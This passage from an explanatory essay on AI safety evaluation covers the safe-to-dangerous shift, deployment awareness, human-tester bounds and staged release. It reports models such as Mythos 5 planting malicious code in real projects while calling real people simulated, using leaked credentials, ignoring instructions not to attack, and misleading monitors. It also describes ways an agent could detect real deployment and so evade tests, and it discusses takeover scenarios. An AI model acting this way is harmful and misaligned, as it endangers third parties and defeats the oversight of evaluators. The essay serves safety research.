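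### Replaying a real incident

Most chains start from a test and work towards deployment, but an incident in July 2026 gave UK AISI a reason to work in the opposite direction. AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5's hacking abilities and had given it access to the open internet. The model tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. During the incident, it described the people it was targeting as simulated. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

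*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the model. The researchers took the model's own summary of its work from just before it submitted the code and added as many as 16 facts, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider or that the internet was real. For each version, they let the model continue with simulated tools and no internet access, and separately asked it whether continuing would harm a real person.

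The added facts changed the model's answers but not its actions. With about four of them, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Even with all 16, it attacked in every run. When the researchers then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

These versions form a chain that begins at a real event. Along the first 16 changes, a distinguisher based on the model's answers would have a large advantage, while one based on its attacks would have none. Nearly all the change in behaviour came at the last link, where the attack rate fell from 100% to 12%. (With only 25 runs, the true rate could be about 3% to 31%.) Mythos 5 could distinguish the situations well enough to answer correctly, but did not act on the difference. An evaluator who only asked it questions would have expected the attacks to stop much earlier.

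Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model used motivated reasoning, in which the goal of finishing the task shaped its conclusions. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers use such files. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found was for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Their evidence for the cause is indirect, because they had no details of how Anthropic trained the model.

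In the replays, every model except Claude Opus 5.5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This result, which covers six of the seven models, depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

The replays can't show how often such an attack would happen in use, because they start when the model is already about to submit the code. The starting point matters a great deal. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, in Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs started from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

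To see whether the behaviour was more general, AISI's researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each beginning after several failed attempts at the task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%. The newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 never did.

Test awareness makes both the high and the low attack rates hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might attack less often if it believed the targets were real. The newer Claude models raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Their low attack rates could reflect better alignment, better recognition of tests or both, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't separate these explanations. They recommend treating bad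 behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. The incident supports this advice, since Mythos 5 made similar claims about real people.

The reasons models gave for stopping also matter. Opus 5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. GPT-5.5 never attempted to deliver malicious code in these exercises, but it might in a deployment where delivery was easier.

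### Common and rare behaviours

Observation works well for common behaviours. If GPT-5.4 misstates tool results in about 200 of every 100,000 replies, a sample of 100,000 replies measures that rate to within about 14%. OpenAI says the limit of its method is roughly one case in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated conversations.

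The company with the coding agent wanted at most one harmful action per million sessions. To show this with 95% confidence, it would need about three million independent sessions without a single harmful action. At 10 million sessions a year, this would take nearly four months of real use, during which the agent could do damage. The judge would also have to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly flagged one session in 10,000, people would have to review about 300 false alarms. They would also never see any harm that the judge missed.

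Unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour are harder still, because no grader exists for them yet. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that an automated audit of simulated replies would have found the calculator behaviour before GPT-5.1 introduced it. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. The researchers conclude from this that no new kind of misalignment occurred in more than about one in 35,000 conversations. Their conclusion assumes that the audit notices anything that appears at least ten times, and a single earlier success is weak evidence for that. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

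Even a very large search may not yield a useful incident rate. After four incidents in which Claude models reached the real internet during hacking tests, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. The review found those four incidents and no others as severe. All four came from tests built by the same outside partner, in which a configuration error had connected the model to the internet while its instructions said it was in a simulation. The rate in those tests was much higher than the average across the reviewed transcripts, and a deployment with more situations like them could have a much higher rate too.

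## The step from a harmless test to a setting where harm is possible

The four incidents in Anthropic's review happened because a configuration error let agents do real damage from inside a test. Evaluators normally prevent such damage, which makes the test different from real use. For the coding agent, this difference is in the last link of the chain, from D_5, where every credential is fake, to D_6, where the credentials work.

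The step from a harmless test to a setting where harm is possible is called the safe-to-dangerous shift. "Safe" refers to how much damage an agent could do in the setting if it tried. An evaluator who doesn't yet trust the agent has to keep that damage small. But an agent that can't change anything is of little use to the company deploying it, so the company has to give it some power to do harm. The shift can be gradual, for example from read access to a live database to write access, which is more dangerous. But on at least one link in the chain, the agent gains a power that no safe test gave it, and nobody can sample its behaviour beyond that link without taking the risk that the test was meant to assess.

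An agent can look for this difference directly. Suppose a ticket asks it to correct a price in the company's online shop. With live credentials, it can make the change, then load the public page from outside and see the new price. In a sandbox, the evaluator has to fake the public page too. A footnote in *Deployment Awareness Matters More Than Evaluation Awareness* describes a check that is harder to fake, in which the agent writes a message to a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many independent computers, and sees it recorded there. *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?*, a companion essay, adds that an agent could try something no evaluator would allow, such as sending spam. That would be risky for a model trying to pass its tests, because the judge would grade the attempt, whereas checking the price is part of doing the task well.

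### Why a pretended deployment doesn't remove the link

If evaluators present one setting as a test and another as deployment, and compare the model's behaviour, both settings still have to be harmless, so both are tests. A capable model could recognise this, behave well in both and still do harm in a real deployment. The comparison would then give an advantage of zero and no information about the last link.

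Measures of awareness have the same problem. Testing whether a probe's score tracks the model's recognition of real deployment requires the model's activations from real deployment.

One possible repair is to argue that the pretended pair is easier to tell apart than the real pair, and then show that the model can't tell even the pretended pair apart. The argument would be a reduction like those in cryptography, showing that any procedure that separates the real pair also separates the pretended one. Nobody has such a proof, and a single overlooked clue could make the claim false. For example, if no test ever sets its clock to next year, the date alone may separate the real pair.

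Realism is also likely to be hard to measure reliably, because a reliable measure would solve a large part of the alignment problem. Developers could use it to improve their tests until a model could not tell them from real use. They could then train the model in those settings and remove any bad behaviour they could identify, except for very rare actions.

UK AISI's July incident shows that bringing a test closer to deployment can let it cause real harm. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute gave agents open internet access because a capable human attacker would have it. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs an agent acted against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that nine of the 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, and that open access is no longer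 standard in the institute's cyber tests. UK AISI now holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. It is building finer network controls that it hopes will keep the tests realistic, but an agent might notice those controls too.

Harmless replicas of such incidents are difficult to interpret. Anthropic built simulated hacking exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model had expressed a belief that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs, and in the rest it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people for bots or actors. Anthropic can't remove this confound, because the replica is in fact a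 simulation. The rates may therefore be higher than in real use, whereas a model that behaves well because it suspects a test would produce rates that are too low.

### Tests of rising realism

A reader of the original argument about the safe-to-dangerous shift suggested a series of increasingly realistic tests, starting with one so artificial that any capable model should recognise it as a test. If the model stopped recognising tests at some level of realism, evaluators could be more confident that it would not recognise more realistic ones. The obvious tests also provide a check, because a capable model that fails to recognise them may be hiding something.

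The same reader saw the main objection, which is that a model that anticipated the experiment could pretend that its detection failed early in the series. This would be harder than recognising tests, because the model would also have to guess where a less perceptive model would start to fail. One of the researchers behind the argument replied that the series might help to extend results from cheap tests to expensive ones, and compared its use against pretence to injecting noise to expose deliberate underperformance. But the series depends on honest reports, and honesty is hard to ensure without measuring performance in real deployment.

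Even honest answers would leave a gap, because realism has more than one dimension. Suppose a model's advantage falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and then to 0 as the evaluator improves the file names, tool responses and simulated users, but even the most realistic test is still harmless. An agent that finds nothing wrong with the files could still look for real effects by changing the price and checking whether the public page had changed.

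### Human testers as an upper bound

The researchers who set out the problem later proposed sending trusted people across the link instead of the untrusted model. The experiment would go as follows:

1. Build two stand-in settings. One closely resembles the real safety tests. The other gives its users real power, including coding tools, a computing cluster and the open internet.
2. Have human experts, with help from AI, explore each setting and try to work out which kind it is. They might check whether the tools return realistic information, for example.
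3. Label the transcripts and use them to fine-tune a classifier head, a small output layer added to the model under evaluation.
4. Treat the best result that the people and the classifier achieve together as an upper bound for a model of roughly expert ability.

The stand-in deployment can cause harm in the same way a real one can, unlike a deployment simulated for the model. This risk is acceptable here because the evaluators trust the people using the system.

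Language models can infer a surprising amount about the source of a text from a short sample, an ability the researchers call truesight. The classifier makes up for people's lack of this ability. Asking the model to use truesight would be unreliable, because it might underperform on purpose. Fine-tuning uses the correct labels and doesn't let the model take any actions, and the researchers think an expert-level model is unlikely to be able to subvert this training.

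The bound is an argument by analogy, since the two stand-in settings differ from the real test and the real deployment. The researchers consider most of these differences tolerable because no adversary is trying to exploit them. Some differences give human testers an advantage over the model. For example, a tester can sense that a simulated user replies too quickly, or know that a software package went out of date after the model's training ended. These advantages loosen the bound but don't make it false.

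Evaluators could reduce testers' advantages over the model by imposing a minimum response time, or by having testers explain their reasoning to a judge, who would discount clues the model could not use. But testers can't forget what they have noticed, and nobody can tell a trained classifier to ignore a clue. The timing advantage may also be small because, as one reader pointed out, an agent can read system clocks and program logs.

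The largest gap the researchers acknowledge is that the experiment doesn't test whether a model can use truesight to choose where to look. An agent might read a few lines of code, guess which team wrote them, and then check the places where that team tends to cut corners. In the experiment, people choose every command before the classifier sees the evidence, so its truesight can't guide the search. The researchers have no strong evidence on whether models can use truesight this way.

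Because expert time is expensive, they suggest starting with cheaper methods:

| Who explores | Strength of the evidence | Safety | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody; a classifier reads only the prompt | Weak | Completely safe | Cheap |
| A weaker model that is already in use | Stronger | Slightly risky | Quite cheap |
| Human experts | An upper bound | Safe | Expensive |
| The untrusted model | The true answer | Maximum risk | Quite cheap |

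The first two methods can expose an unrealistic test with little effort. But the researchers don't expect released models to be trying hard to find out which setting they are in, so a failure to tell the settings apart would be only weak evidence that the test is realistic. A reader asked why evaluators couldn't prompt the models to try, which seems worth doing.

The proposal covers models up to about the level of human experts. The researchers expect sufficiently superhuman models to recognise tests, and they doubt that anyone can bound this ability without substantial progress on the hard parts of alignment. They aim to show that some weaker models are trustworthy enough to monitor stronger ones. Without such monitors, safe deployment might require a person to review every action. Even a successful bound on a model's ability to recognise tests wouldn't rule out scheming. For instance, a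 model that imitates characters might take on a harmful one for the first time in deployment without having recognised the earlier tests.

Nobody appears to have run the full experiment. EvalDetectBench is close to the cheaper methods, but its judges read finished transcripts and no human testers explored the settings. *Updates on AISI's work* describes a trial that did involve exploration, which UK AISI reported in April 2026. The institute put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. The trial had no deployment to compare with, so it can't be used to calculate an advantage, but it shows that evaluators can easily leave clues.

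A completed experiment would also be limited by its sample size. Suppose the testers judge 200 independent sessions, half from each setting, and get 110 right. Their advantage is 0.10 with a margin of error of about 0.14, so the upper limit is 0.24. Reducing the margin to 0.002 would take nearly a million sessions.

Counting only the cases in which a tester is certain would take less time. If testers explored 1,500 deployment sessions and were never certain that one was real, we could say with 95% confidence that signs that convince them occur in less than about 0.2% of sessions. At two hours per session, this would take 3,000 hours. This count is also more relevant to a model that behaves well by default and does harm only when it is sure that a session is real. But the agents in Anthropic's incidents worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run, so testers might miss clues in two hours that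 such an agent would find.

### A deployment that changes as the world reacts

When a deployment begins, there is little evidence that it has begun, but the evidence builds up over time. After a month, the company's repository contains the agent's own changes and the engineers' complaints about them, and other customers may have written about the product online. *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?* mentions that a model that finds no text on the internet in its own style might conclude that nobody has released it yet. Finding such text would then suggest that it has been released.

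D_k is therefore a series of distributions that depend partly on what M does. Testers can't easily bound this change in advance, because their stand-in deployment would need to include a world that had already adapted to the model. The drift can also add up: if each week's distribution is at most 0.0005 from the next week's in total variation distance, the bound after a year is 0.026, or 13 times the allowance for one link. The company can at least measure the agent's behaviour while it runs.

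Tests connected to the outside world can change in the same way. In its incident, UK AISI found that one agent had left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. Anthropic likewise suspects that a Claude Opus 4.7 agent encountered accounts left by other AI agents in the real company's system it was attacking. Runs that affect one another are not independent samples, so the usual margins of error would be too small.

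### Situations with no counterpart in a test

A model may be able to recognise deployment without finding any flaw in its surroundings. *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?* describes a model that estimates how much its situation would cost to stage and considers whether any evaluator would pay that much. If the model is working inside an AI company, with years of consistent internal records and colleagues who answer its questions, the expense of building such a setting would be good evidence that it is real. The essay conjectures, without formal proof, that powerful models will often meet such situations when the stakes are high, because important work requires a lot of real information.

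Such situations, like the rare sign of real deployment in the first section, may add very little to the total variation distance even if the model does harm in every one.

One objection is that a model can't know when a test takes place. A setting that looks like 2028 could be a test staged in 2032, when the details are much easier to fake. According to the essay, a model confident of seizing power in 2028 can disregard this possibility, because if it succeeded, nobody would run the later test. This reply is weaker for smaller harms, because a model that planned to steal some money would still leave people able to test it in 2032.

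Another critic, commenting on *Deployment Awareness Matters More Than Evaluation Awareness*, doubts that deployment awareness is the right thing to measure. A model might wait for one laboratory where it expects to have the access it needs. Evidence that it can't recognise deployment in general would then be falsely reassuring. A bound on the distributions would cover this strategy only if D_k included that laboratory's sessions.

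The most promising countermeasure in the essay is to test models on work that an organisation actually does, using its real data. Even then, the test has to be "unhooked from reality". For example, a researcher might submit a real grant proposal and then test whether a model would sabotage it, hiding the confirmation email and anything else that showed the deadline had passed. This might be manageable for one proposal, but it would be much harder for months of work across a company.

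### A billion uses against ten thousand tests

Even if D_0 and D_k are identical, testing can also miss the best opportunities for a misaligned model, because there are far fewer tests than uses. Suppose each session has a score for how good an opportunity it offers such a model, and the scores follow a standard Gaussian distribution. A score above 3.7 occurs about once in 10,000 sessions, and a score above 6.0 about once in a billion. With 10,000 tests and a billion uses, the chance that the best opportunity falls among the tests is about 1 in 100,000.

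Suppose a model does harm whenever the score is above 5.6, which happens about once in 100 million sessions. The tests have a 0.01% chance of catching it, and it does harm about ten times in use. Every link in the chain has an advantage of zero, and the harm rate is the same in testing and in use. If one of those ten actions could cause a catastrophe, the average rate gives little assurance of safety.

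*Deployment Awareness Matters More Than Evaluation Awareness* notes that if a model reasoned perfectly about its position, every deployment situation would need a test that the model could not tell apart from it. In practice, only the safety-critical situations need one, so evaluators could focus on rare, high-stakes cases instead of sampling typical ones. If all 10,000 tests came from sessions scoring above 5, the model would cause harm in about 350 of them. But evaluators would have to know which situations score that high and make convincing versions of them.

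UK AISI acknowledged similar limits when it tested whether models would sabotage safety research. It warned in April 2026 that its results could not rule out sabotage in real conditions, partly because it had tested a limited number of scenarios.

### Staged release

A company can also split the last link into smaller steps. It might first let the coding agent read live systems while engineers apply its changes, then let the agent write to those systems but not delete anything, and finally give it full permissions. Each stage is a real deployment, so the company can run the agent there and apply the judge.

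Granting permissions in stages replaces one large unobserved link with several smaller observed ones. Suppose the harm rate in the second stage is 0.2%, and the company has reason to believe that full permissions would raise it by at most two percentage points. It should expect at most 11 harmful actions in the first 500 sessions with full permissions, and it can stop after the first. The measured rate at each stage replaces the bound carried over from earlier stages, so old errors do not accumulate. However, a small stage can't establish a very low rate, since 500 sessions without harm are consistent with a rate of up to 0.6%.

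Developers already restrict some releases. Kumari reports that Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to trusted organisations in April 2026 because it could find and exploit security flaws. Mythos 5 later remained restricted to selected cybersecurity partners, while Claude Fable 5 was cleared for wider release. Possible misuse and US export controls prompted these restrictions, which were not intended to measure a link. They would also measure one imperfectly, because security specialists probably use a model differently from the general public.

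Staged release works only if people notice early failures. Anthropic found one of its four incidents in August 2026, about seven months after it happened. An initial search of roughly 141,000 transcripts missed it because the search left out some transcripts in which the agent had internet access. Monitors can also miss failures. In tests on the Mythos 5 incident, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Newer monitors built to block sandbox escapes caught the behaviour reliably.

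The failures also have to be recoverable. UK AISI stopped its runs within an hour of the alert, but the harmful activity had begun three days earlier. In Anthropic's incident, the malicious package that Mythos 5 uploaded was public for less than an hour. In that time 15 systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

An overeager agent's mistakes are likely to appear at an early stage, but a strategic model can wait, because it can tell from its permissions when the company is still able to undo the damage. *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?* describes staged release as a valid precaution but a weak defence against a powerful model that might try to take over. The company could stop before the last stage and never let the coding agent delete backups, but engineers would then have to do the remaining jobs themselves.
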